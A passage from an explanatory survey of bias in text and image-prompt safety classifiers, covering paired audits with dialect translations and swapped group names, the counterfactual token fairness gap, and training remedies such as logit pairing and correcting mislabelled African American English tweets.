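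Typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts. After subtracting their effect, the false-positive rate was still 28.3 points higher for Chicano English and 16.8 points higher for AAE. The typo control matters more for the other two filters. Typos matched to AAE raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 points for AAE itself. Typos also account for more than a third of the Moderation API's lost detections in AAE and about 60% of those in Jamaican English.

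Typos are an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliar wording because they can garble the words that make a prompt harmful. NSFW-T scored one gory prompt 0.77 in its original spelling and 0.13 after typos that included "grotgsque" for "grotesque". Typos also don't change word choice or formality, while the translations changed both.

Indian English had almost no effect on NSFW-T or the Moderation API. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the features of particular dialects and not to non-standard English in general. For the harmful prompts, a simpler explanation is that GPT-5.4 hardly changed them. The Indian English versions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.97 to the SAE originals, compared with 0.81 for AAE and 0.70 for Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues followed the translation method of the benchmark *EnDive* (2025) but skipped its step of removing near-identical translations,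 to preserve the natural distribution of dialect inputs.

The harmless prompts are better evidence for their conclusion. The Indian English versions were about as far from the originals as the Singaporean ones (0.75 and 0.74), but NSFW-T flagged 15.7% of the Indian English prompts and 21.3% of the Singaporean ones. Other systems did react to Indian English. LatentGuard's false-positive rate fell by two thirds. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety text to a prompt instead of blocking it, pulled the image away from the request for about 40% of the harmless Indian English prompts, compared with 20% in SAE. That measure is coarse, based on a drop in the similarity between image and request.

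The translations might also have changed the meaning of the prompts. To check, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect versions back into SAE and compared the results with the originals. Both texts are in SAE, so a scorer's sensitivity to dialect can't distort the comparison. The Moderation API gave both texts the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave both the same rating on a five-point harm scale in 94.9%. A model trained to compare the content of two texts classified 98.5% of pairs as having the same meaning.

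This makes large changes in meaning unlikely, although a good translator might also repair an error when translating back. The evidence is weakest for harmless prompts in Chicano English, to which the filters reacted most strongly. The content model classified 93.2% of these as having kept their meaning, the lowest share for any dialect. Their CLIP text similarity to the originals was 0.61, barely above the 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. But images generated from the two versions were much more alike than images from different prompts (0.88 against 0.65), so the versions probably differ mostly in style.

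### Who writes the dialect

No speaker of AAE wrote or checked the AAE prompts in *Not Safe for All*. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the prompts represent any community, and they acknowledge that the translations may reproduce stereotypes. In *EnDive*, translations made by a similar method scored at least 6.02 out of 7 in human ratings of faithfulness, fluency and formality, which is encouraging. But a language model told to write in a dialect may use more dialect features than a speaker would. One harmless prompt asks for a photograph of an unmade bed in soft window light. GPT-5.4's AAE version has the light coming through "da window" and still ends with lens settings and "8k". NSFW-T's score rose from 0.07 to 0.69, but we can't infer from this how it would score a prompt typed by an AAE speaker.

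Audits that use real speakers' texts usually lack paired versions of the same text. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the toxicity classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in SAE. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the SAE tweets, and the score for "identity hate" was almost nine times as high for AAE. The two sets contained different tweets, so this was not a paired audit. To calculate false-positive rates, Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but concedes that some could be toxic.

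That assumption matters because the median toxicity score for the AAE tweets was only about 0.05. A minority of high-scoring tweets must therefore account for most of the average, and any real insults in the sample would probably be in that minority. The dialect labels came from the same kind of statistical model that Sap and colleagues used, and it labeled a tweet consisting of the abbreviation "Smh" as AAE.

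Ghimire's interactive demonstration contains sentence pairs, though the benchmark doesn't use them. In one pair, the classifier gives 0.68 to a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman and 0.90 to the same sentence about a Muslim man. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second sentence, while a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. The share of verdicts that change in an audit therefore depends on the threshold as well as the classifier.

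*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) tested how well five language models judge toxicity in 60 varieties of ten languages. The tests started with English statements that people had rated for toxicity. For the English dialects, the researchers used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites Standard American English sentences using a dialect's grammatical rules, so every version of a statement should deserve the same rating.

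A 2024 preprint of the study covers three models and gives results for each dialect. With the ratings grouped into three levels, Aya-23 agreed with the human raters on 61.2% of the statements in SAE and 57.1% in AAE, and Mistral-NeMo agreed on 63.5% and 59.4%. Both models were 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points less accurate on each of the ten English dialects than on SAE. The gap was much larger for some dialects of other languages. Mistral-NeMo's accuracy was 53.7% in standard Finnish and at most 43.9% in any Finnish dialect.

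The dialects rank differently here than in *Not Safe for All*. Chicano English lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Aya-23 and 1.9 for Mistral-NeMo, while Indian English lowered it by 3.3 and 4.6. The two studies used different rewriters, classifiers, texts and measures, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. At the least, an audit's result for "Indian English" applies to one rewriter's version of the dialect.

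Two choices in the preprint probably hide some of the models' sensitivity to dialect. Its prompt tells the models that the statements are in various dialects, and Sap and colleagues found that people rated AAE tweets less harshly when they knew the dialect. Its consistency score also compares overall accuracy in SAE with overall accuracy in a dialect, not the verdicts on each pair. A model that went from right to wrong on 10% of the statements and from wrong to right on another 10% would get a perfect score, so the models could have changed many verdicts despite their English scores of 96% to 98%. Still, the loss from dialect is small compared with the models' general disagreement with people. Averaged over all varieties, the three models matched the human ratings only about half the time.

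*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) compares two ways of signalling a speaker's background to models that classify hate speech, inserting a phrase that names the speaker's linguistic identity and inserting features of the dialect. The dialect features reversed the models' classifications more often than the explicit phrases did, and larger models were more robust.

### Swapping group names in commercial services

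Replacing a group name changes a text much less than translating it, so researchers can control the edit more tightly. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They paired 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant groups, then used them in 25,738 sentence pairs based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

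Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every sample and for every service. The term "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people usually got slightly lower scores than the term "white", and terms for women and black people had small effects. The largest effect of all was that of terms for Muslims and Jews on Amazon's scores, but it disappeared in hateful sentences, possibly because those sentences already score near the maximum and a group name can't raise the score much further. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

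The paired test and ordinary error rates sometimes gave different results. Google's service had such high false-positive rates on texts about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected swapping the terms to have a large effect, but it didn't. They suggest that the service may have reacted to other words in those texts, such as "Islam". If so, someone who looked only at the false-positive rate would have blamed the wrong words, and rewriting the training data to balance those words might not have helped.

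A swap is a fair test only if the sentence means the same thing about both groups. To make this likely, Hartmann and colleagues used neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences. They reported harmless and hateful texts separately because the assumption of equal meaning is more likely to hold for harmless ones. The real posts also have the sampling problem that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments. Of the posts that contained one of the neutral terms, 85% were labeled "hate speech".

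Hartmann and colleagues ran the swaps in spring 2024 and repeated them that summer with consistent results. The services may have changed since then. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, one of them, Perspective API, will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another service.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. It also describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An audit of such a service is valid only for the version the auditors queried, and they may not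 know which version that was.

The same paper comes with Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can keep studying the classifier. These scores will be of limited use for paired audits, because auditors need scores for any new rewrites and won't be able to get them after December.

### How much any rewording would change

If a classifier reverses its verdict on 10% of texts after a change of dialect, this means little if any other change of wording also reverses 10%. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in tests of language models. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

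Their explanation is that no edit to a text changes only the intended attribute. Each one also changes particular words, and a model may react to those. They therefore recommend comparing every targeted rewrite with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. On two of three medical questions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text changed 5% or 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% of the text changed 13% or 14%. Without matching, a classifier could look biased when a heavy translation into dialect is compared with a light paraphrase, or unbiased when a one-word swap is compared with a heavy one.

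Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models had appeared sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of 120 statistical tests against the matched paraphrases were significant, all involving exaggerated, emotional wording and the smaller model. Repeating the unchanged prompt was not an adequate baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the targeted edit had more effect than the random variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it had no more effect than a paraphrase.

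The method can still detect real bias. When Yang and colleagues changed professional biographies from male to female, the model Qwen3-32B became less likely to call the person a professor rather than a nurse. Its answers changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than they did after paraphrasing, but its scores moved consistently in one direction. An audit that counted only changed answers would have barely detected this. Scores are also useful for moderation because another site may set its threshold where the same shift changes verdicts.

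Yang and colleagues tested general language models on medical questions, hiring biographies and similar tasks, so their 14% doesn't carry over to harmful-content classifiers. Their baseline is also strict if some paraphrases alter the meaning, and a result that doesn't exceed it doesn't prove that the attribute has no effect. But the reasoning applies to any paired audit, and few of the dialect results above include such a baseline.

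The round-trip check in *Not Safe for All* gives a rough estimate of how much rewording alone affects the Moderation API. Translating a Standard American English prompt into a dialect and back rewords it, and the API changed its verdict on 2.2% of the harmful prompts after this. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 points for African American English and 4.6 for Jamaican English, but by only 1.9 for Chicano English and 1.5 for Singaporean English. The comparison isn't exact, because changes from rewording can cancel out, while these are net losses. Still, the two smaller losses are small enough that rewording alone might explain them.

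Kim and colleagues report no such figure for NSFW-T. Random instability probably doesn't explain the 28-point rise in its false-positive rate, since random changes would go in both directions. A consistent reaction to casual style is more plausible. The Chicano English version of a prompt about a train at a station ends with the lights "all glowing and stuff" and scores 0.93, against 0.15 for the original. Speakers of many kinds of English write "and stuff". A third version of each prompt, in casual SAE, would help separate the effects of dialect and informality. If the casual version scored just as high, the filter would still be unfair to people who write informally, but training it on Chicano English would address only part of the problem.

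### From a gap to its cause

Even a well-controlled comparison doesn't show how the classifier acquired the gap in its scores. The paired scores could look the same whether the classifier learned to penalise AAE from an unbalanced sample or from wrong labels, and these problems need different remedies. Auditors of a commercial service can't inspect its training data to find out which occurred. To test a remedy, researchers need a classifier they can retrain, as Kim and colleagues did with NSFW-T's architecture after their audit.

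## Training experiments that swap identity terms

Researchers have used swapped identity terms not only to audit classifiers but also to train out their dependence on group names.

### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced the measure that most of these experiments use. Let f(x) be the toxicity score of a text x, between 0 and 1, and let Φ(x) be the set of copies in which a program has replaced the identity term with another term from a fixed list. The counterfactual token fairness gap of the text is

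gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all copies x′ in Φ(x)

and the gap of a dataset is the average over all its texts that have such copies. For example, their baseline classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98. The score was 0.02 with "straight", 0.04 with "Christian", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim". Over these four swaps the gap is (0.96 + 0.94 + 0.70 + 0.52) / 4 = 0.78.

The gap is calculated from scores, so it doesn't depend on where a site sets its threshold. Like Dixon and colleagues' sum, it doesn't measure how high the scores are overall, so a classifier that gave all five sentences 0.61 would have a gap of zero.

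Fawkes and Evans's proof implies that equal error rates don't guarantee a small gap, and Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier with a small gap can still have unequal error rates. It could ignore identity terms and still make more mistakes on comments that mention one group, because those comments are harder to judge.

### Masking, copying and pairing

Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Of the 50 identity terms in Dixon and colleagues' list, they used 35 in training and kept 15 back. They compared three remedies:

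- Masking replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The classifier can tell that a comment mentions a group, but not which one.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies to the training data, each with the label of its original.
- A pair-consistency loss, which they call counterfactual logit pairing, penalises the classifier for scoring a comment and its copy differently.

In the third method, the program draws one random swapped copy x′ of each comment x during training. The network computes a raw number g for each, which it would normally convert into a score between 0 and 1. The training objective for the comment is then

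J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction and λ sets the weight of consistency. The copy needs no label, since the second term only compares the two outputs. The same penalty works for any two texts that should get the same verdict, such as a text and its paraphrase.

The researchers measured the gap on harmless comments from a different forum, limited to about ten words because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short comment. The last two columns of the table show the average difference in error rates between pairs of identity terms.

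| Training method | Gap, listed terms | Gap, held-out terms | Difference in false-positive rates | Difference in false-negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
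| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Overall ranking quality hardly changed under any method. Masking removed the gap by construction, but the shared score was high. "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, the same score as "Some people are gay". Strong pairing gave both sentences a score of 0.14.

The swapped copies had surprisingly little effect. "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82, and on harmless template sentences the gap grew from 0.180 to 0.226. In theory, toggling a cue in every comment makes it uninformative, but with 35 terms this requires 34 copies of each comment. Suppose each term occurs in 100 comments, of which 60 are toxic for "gay" and 10 for every other term. If each comment gets one copy with a randomly chosen replacement, "gay" gains about 100 copies, 10 of them toxic, and its toxic share falls from 60% to 35%. The share for the other terms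 is still about 11%. The shares become equal only if every comment gets all 34 copies. The number of copies may therefore explain part of the weak result, though a network can also fail to learn an invariance that its data support.

### Swaps that change the harm

Some swaps change the correct label, as replacing "women" with "chefs" did in the kitchen example. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. One of their examples is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first uses a group's name as an insult. Stereotypes create many asymmetric pairs, because a sentence that repeats an old slander about one group may just sound odd when it names another.

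They checked how much asymmetric swaps mattered by comparing the strongest pairing model with the baseline on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The baseline correctly flagged 83 comments that the pairing model missed, and an author judged 27 of these to have asymmetric swaps. The pairing model correctly flagged 20 that the baseline missed, none of which had asymmetric swaps. Asymmetry thus accounts for about a third of the newly missed comments.

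Garg and colleagues reasoned that asymmetric swaps should be rarer among harmless comments, although "black power" turning into "white power" is an exception. They therefore tried applying the pairing loss only to harmless comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, close to the 0.010 that resulted from pairing all comments. This seems to happen because the network stores each word as a vector, and the penalty pushed the vectors for identity terms together. In a version with a larger λ, the average similarity between them was 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the baseline. Once the vectors are nearly the same, the network has little basis for treating the groups differently in any comment.

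Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, choose the swaps more carefully. They use GPT-2, an early generative language model, to compute how likely each sentence is, and keep a swapped copy only if it is at least as likely as the original. A sentence that repeats a stereotype about Muslims should become less likely with most other group names, so the classifier is not trained to treat those versions the same way. Swaps are kept when the groups are interchangeable in the sentence.

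The filter's judgments partly match human ones. Three annotators were given posts from Gab, a far-right social network, with the group name blanked out. The test used 500 posts in which the original name was the most likely of all the candidates, and the annotators picked that name from four options 75% of the time. In a harder test, they chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hate and plausibility, and they agreed with the model only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators also helped write the paper.

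With these swaps, the pairing loss left the F1 score unchanged at 73.3 on a corpus of Gab posts and raised it from 78.5 to 82.0 on posts from a white-supremacist forum. Pairing only the non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had tried, gave 70.0 and 77.6. False positives also became more even across group names. On news sentences, the standard deviation of the false-positive measure fell from 6.6 to 2.4 for the Gab classifier and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the forum classifier. The spread in how much hate the classifiers caught changed little, from 38.3 to 37.5 and from 40.8 to 42.8. The paper also reports smaller token gaps, but it computes them from the cosine similarity of the outputs, so they aren't comparable with Garg and colleagues' figures.

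A weakness of the likelihood rule is that it works in only one direction. "That's so straight" is probably a less likely sentence than "That's so gay", so the rule would drop the swap if the training data contained the insult but keep it if they contained the harmless version. In the second case, the loss would pull the two scores together. This should be uncommon, because unlikely sentences are rare in the data.

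*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) uses the labels in Civil Comments, a large set of news-site comments that people rated for toxicity and identity attacks, to generate swaps only where identity shouldn't influence the label. (The appendix gives the condition as an identity-attack score of 0.5 or more, which is probably a misprint because it would select the wrong comments.) The *TIDE* lexicon has 15,123 identity terms and related forms, with notes on meaning that help to separate "black" the colour from "black" the group.

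Pairing on these swaps gave weak results. Klu and Sethi report that, compared with the original classifier, the share of test pairs whose verdict flips rose by 0.34 percentage points with swapped terms, by 0.37 when they deleted terms that appear on an older keyword list, and by 0.08 when they deleted the terms their own tool had found. For comments about homosexuality, the share fell by 0.30 to 0.74 points. They describe deleting their tool's terms as an improvement, and it did better than the keyword list, but none of the three methods reduced flips overall. They partly blame their software, which could pair each comment with only one copy.

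Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended pair consistency to the open-ended answers of language models in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They first labelled each pair of prompts by whether race or gender should change the answer. Their training objectives slowed the growth of unwanted differences during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it.

### Longer lists of terms

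If swapping works only for the terms on the list, a longer list should help. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) start from ten known pairs such as "man" and "woman". For each term, they find the ten nearest words in a word-embedding model, which places words that occur in similar contexts close together. They combine these words into candidate pairs and keep a pair if its two words have enough neighbours in common. The resulting pairs include sensible ones like "father" and "mother" and odd ones like "guy" and "wife".

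Every classifier was tested on swaps from the long list, and the benefit of training with only the ten original pairs carried over poorly to new pairs. On a hate-speech dataset, adding copies from the ten pairs reduced the token gap from 0.067 to 0.057, while copies from the long list reduced it to 0.031. On Wikipedia comments, where the baseline gap was only 0.0084, the ten pairs did not reduce it and the long list roughly halved it. The long-list training also included masked copies, which may account for some of its advantage. None of the tests used terms missing from the long list.

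Garg and colleagues' results on held-out identity terms support the same conclusion. Their best pairing model nearly eliminated the gap on terms used in training but reduced it by only about a sixth on held-out terms.

Strong pairing also made the classifier miss more toxic comments. On the Wikipedia comments, Wadhwa and colleagues' strongest loss reduced the token gap by 90%, but the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught fell from 82.7% to 73.3%. Overall accuracy still rose from 91.7% to 92.5%, because most comments are harmless and the classifier wrongly flagged fewer of them. Training on the swapped copies instead raised the share of toxic comments caught to 85.2%, with a few more false positives.

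### Crude swaps and fluent rewrites in Dutch

Word lists also miss indirect references to a group. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022), a language model told to "make this not about Muslims" changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" as well as "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". Fryer and colleagues used such rewrites to test classifiers, not to train them, and had people check that each one was fluent and kept its label. They suspected that newer classifiers would be more sensitive to fluency, which would make clumsy word swaps less useful.

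Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared both kinds of rewrite as training data. They listed 85 Dutch terms for social groups, found 2,649 social media posts that contained one, and made altered copies in four ways. The first method, following Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, swapped in other listed terms and kept the results that GPT-2 rated at least as likely as the original post. The second swapped terms using a dictionary that matched them by type of group and part of speech. In the other two, a language model rewrote the posts, with the list in one and a free choice of replacement in the other.

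The likelihood method often produced bad Dutch. It put adjectives where nouns belonged and turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young". The dictionary method did better but still produced the Dutch equivalent of speaking "Latina" as a language. The language model that could choose replacements freely produced the most natural posts, though it once replaced a football club's colours with terms for levels of education.

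Bauer and colleagues then further trained BERTje, a Dutch language model, on each set of copies. They tested it on 34 short templates, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group term. The last column gives the equalised odds difference, which compares true- and false-positive rates across types of group. Lower is better in every column except the first.

| Copies used in training | Number of copies | Gap, harmless templates | Gap, toxic templates | Average gap | Equalised odds difference |
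|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood-filtered swaps | 49,104 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary swaps | 20,393 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Language model with list | 21,562 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The paper concludes that the crude swaps improved fairness and the fluent rewrites did not, particularly for the toxic class. Its results only partly support this. The likelihood-filtered swaps, which had the worst grammar, did perform best. But all four methods reduced the average gap and the equalised odds difference while widening the gap on toxic templates. The free rewrites beat the dictionary swaps on all three measures.

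The reported advantage in classification quality is also doubtful. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.79 for both word-swap methods and 0.61 for both language-model methods. But averaging each model's F1 scores over the four classes (from "appropriate" to "violent") gives between 0.61 and 0.63 for every model, including the baseline. The paper probably used different kinds of average for its summary figures.

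The likelihood method could have performed best because it produced more than twice as many copies as any other. The amount of data doesn't explain the order of the other methods, because the free rewrites were the smallest set and came second on both summary measures. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that extra data may account for some of the performance gains, and suggest varying its amount. A model trained for equally long on unswapped posts would be a useful control.

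Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise and so widened the gap on toxic templates. A simpler possibility is that the retrained models became more reluctant to flag anything. They correctly classified about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and 81% to 84% of appropriate posts, up from 72%. Because the study computes the gap from labels, a shift like this affects it even if the scores depend on group names as much as before. Suppose that changing the group name moves a score by up to 0.1 either way, with harmless templates centred on 0.5 and toxic ones on 0.8. The group name then affects verdicts only on harmless templates at a threshold of 0.5, and only on toxic ones at 0.8. This can't be the full explanation, because the average gap would stay the same in the example, whereas it fell in all four experiments. Reporting the gap in scores as well would have shown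 how much of the improvement came from scores depending less on group names.

### Error rates across groups

Equal scores on swapped sentences matter to users mainly if they make error rates on real comments more equal, and the training experiments provide less evidence on this. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, strong pairing halved the differences in false-positive rates but increased those in false-negative rates by more than a third. A weak penalty (λ = 0.05) reduced both slightly and is arguably the paper's best result, even though it removed only half of the token gap.

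Improving a classifier on one fairness measure does not always improve it on another. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, reweighted the examples in Civil Comments without swapping any terms. The new classifier was better at ranking harmless comments about each of eight groups below toxic comments that mentioned no group. However, at a threshold of 0.5, its error rate was higher on comments mentioning black people than on comments mentioning no group, and reweighting widened this gap from 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points. For comments mentioning gay people, the gap shrank from 16.5 to 12.6 points.

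Recent classifiers may also under-detect hate speech against women, a problem that most of these experiments don't target. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 templates, each filled in with seven group names. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when the sentences were otherwise identical. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates where one model missed the version about women, it explained that the statement didn't target a group or was personal dislike, but cited protected status for at least one other group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

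A pairing loss that covers only harmless comments doesn't target this kind of error. Training would also have to include hateful pairs, where swapping the identity term is most likely to change how harmful the comment is.

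## Training experiments that rewrite dialect

Annotators often mislabel harmless African American English (AAE) as offensive, and a counterfactual rewrite of the text keeps that label. Swapping group names mostly avoids this problem. Annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic, according to research that Sabadin and colleagues review.

Suppose annotators wrongly mark 20% of harmless AAE tweets and 5% of harmless SAE tweets as toxic, and the training set has equal numbers of both. A developer adds a translation of every tweet into the other dialect, with the same label. Now 12.5% of harmless tweets in each dialect are mislabeled. The classifier no longer has a reason to treat the dialects differently, but the share of wrong labels on harmless SAE tweets has risen from 5% to 12.5%, and AAE speakers are still worse off than SAE speakers were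 at the start. Correcting the labels could bring the AAE rate down to 5%.

### Using the translation to correct the label

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, turned the rewriting round. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its SAE translation deserve the same label. If annotators called the tweet toxic and the translation looks harmless, the label is suspect. Their procedure had four steps:

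1. They took 86,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, 32,000 of them toxic, and estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model. This gave 8,260 toxic AAE tweets.
2. They showed the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate each AAE tweet. One example turns "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday", which is all the sentence means in AAE.
3. They ran two classifiers on the translations, one trained on the original tweets and one on the translated tweets. If either found the translation harmless, they changed the label of the AAE tweet to harmless.
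4. They trained a new classifier on the original tweets with the corrected labels.

The translations serve only to check labels, so the training set still contains the original tweets. The procedure changed 954 labels, about 12% of the toxic AAE tweets. One of these tweets was a request to retweet "if you fuck with this", which GPT-3 correctly translated as "if you like this".

Zhou and colleagues compared this with several general methods for removing unwanted cues. In the ensemble method, the main classifier trains alongside a simple one that sees only the estimated dialect. This reduces what the main classifier gains from learning the dialect cue, and the developer discards the simple classifier after training. The AFLite filter removes examples that simple classifiers label correctly, since those probably contain shortcuts. DataMaps sorts examples by how confidently a model assigns the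 right label over the course of training, and the developer trains only on the easy, the ambiguous or the hard ones. The filtered sets keep a third of the data, so the comparison also includes a classifier trained on a random third.

| Training data or method | F1 | False-positive rate on AAE tweets (%) | Gap in tweets flagged, by author's race (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 92.3 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 1.74 |
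| Ensemble with dialect-only classifier | 92.3 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 1.67 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 92.5 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 1.80 |
| DataMaps, hard | 92.6 | 13.7 | 5.3 | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 91.9 | 19.5 | 7.8 | 1.94 |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7 | 3.7 | 1.53 |

The last two columns compare how often each classifier flagged tweets by African American and by white authors, in a separate sample of 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so Zhou and colleagues assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

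Correcting the labels worked best on every measure of bias. Training on the hard examples came close on false positives, but it lowered the flag rate for each group's tweets by about 0.9 points, which raised the ratio between the two rates. The general methods assume the labels are correct and treat dialect as a cue that happens to accompany them, so they leave wrong labels unchanged. The small loss in F1 is hard to interpret because the test labels have the same bias, and some of the answers counted as errors may be right.

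The improvement in the last two columns comes from a small number of tweets. About 9% of the survey participants whose tweets were sampled were African American. If they wrote the same share of the tweets, the sample contains roughly 1,100 tweets by African American authors, and the drop in the share flagged, from 12.6% to 10.6%, is about 22 tweets.

The procedure also changes labels only from toxic to harmless, and only for AAE tweets. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets as harmless would probably have lowered the false-positive rate on AAE too, so it would have been a useful control. The best evidence that the corrections were better than random is that the first three authors read 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed, on average, with 84% of the changes. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 tweets lost a toxic label that the authors would have kept.

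### When the translation is milder than the original

Label correction fails if the translator removes the harm along with the dialect. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) give reason to worry about this in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*. They collected AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and four AAE speakers wrote SAE versions. They had GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the smaller Flan-T5 translate in both directions.

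The models removed a larger share of offensive words when translating into SAE than into AAE. Some of this removal is good translation, since the human translators also used fewer listed offensive terms (0.54 per tweet, against 0.78 in the AAE originals). But AAE speakers also rated the models' translations into SAE lower for preserving meaning and tone. This held even for texts with no listed terms, so the models were misreading the dialect as well as removing offensive words. For example, ChatGPT translated "since a juvi", which means since the speaker was a juvenile, as "since my time in juvenile detention".

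These models are old and newer ones translate better, but they may also tidy up the text. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which generates toxic training data, compares several ways of rewriting one hateful sentence and notes that language models and back-translation tend to return grammatical but weaker versions. If translation turns an insult into a mild complaint, the classifier will classify the translation as harmless and the insult will lose its toxic label.

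Translating the SAE version back into AAE can help catch translations that lose harmful content. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does this for sentiment, comparing AAE and SAE verdicts only on texts whose verdict is the same after translation to SAE and back. The same check could help correct labels. If the classifier flags the original and the back-translation but not the SAE version, the dialect is the likely reason, and the label should change. If it flags only the original, the translator probably lost something harmful, and a person should read the tweet.

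### Retraining a prompt filter on dialect

Kim and colleagues rewrote in the other direction, from SAE into dialect, and kept the labels. Keeping the labels was safer in their case because their harmful and harmless prompts came from separate sources, so no annotator had judged the dialect versions. After auditing NSFW-T, they retrained DistilBERT, the small network it is built on, using the same prompts and dialect translations. They held out a tenth of the prompts, with all their dialect versions, for testing.

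All training sets were the same size, about 4,150 prompts, and differed only in their share of SAE. Kim and colleagues trained ten classifiers in each condition with different random seeds. They divided the test prompts into twelve groups, one for each combination of dialect (including SAE) and label, and reported accuracy on the group where it was lowest. The false-positive gap is the average absolute difference between a dialect's false-positive rate and SAE's. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds.

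| SAE share of training set | Training method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | False-positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.17 ± 17.30 | 11.47 ± 7.35 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.58 ± 19.71 | 5.24 ± 6.80 |
| 99.5% | Group-balanced sampling | 90.79 ± 16.61 | 3.00 ± 5.56 |
| 99.5% | Group-balanced sampling and worst-group loss | 91.50 ± 17.23 | 2.93 ± 5.92 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.54 ± 0.99 | 0.12 ± 0.25 |
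| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95 ± 0.14 | 0.00 |

The classifiers trained only on SAE had a mean accuracy of 95% but did badly on harmless prompts from some groups. They caught harmful prompts equally well in every dialect.

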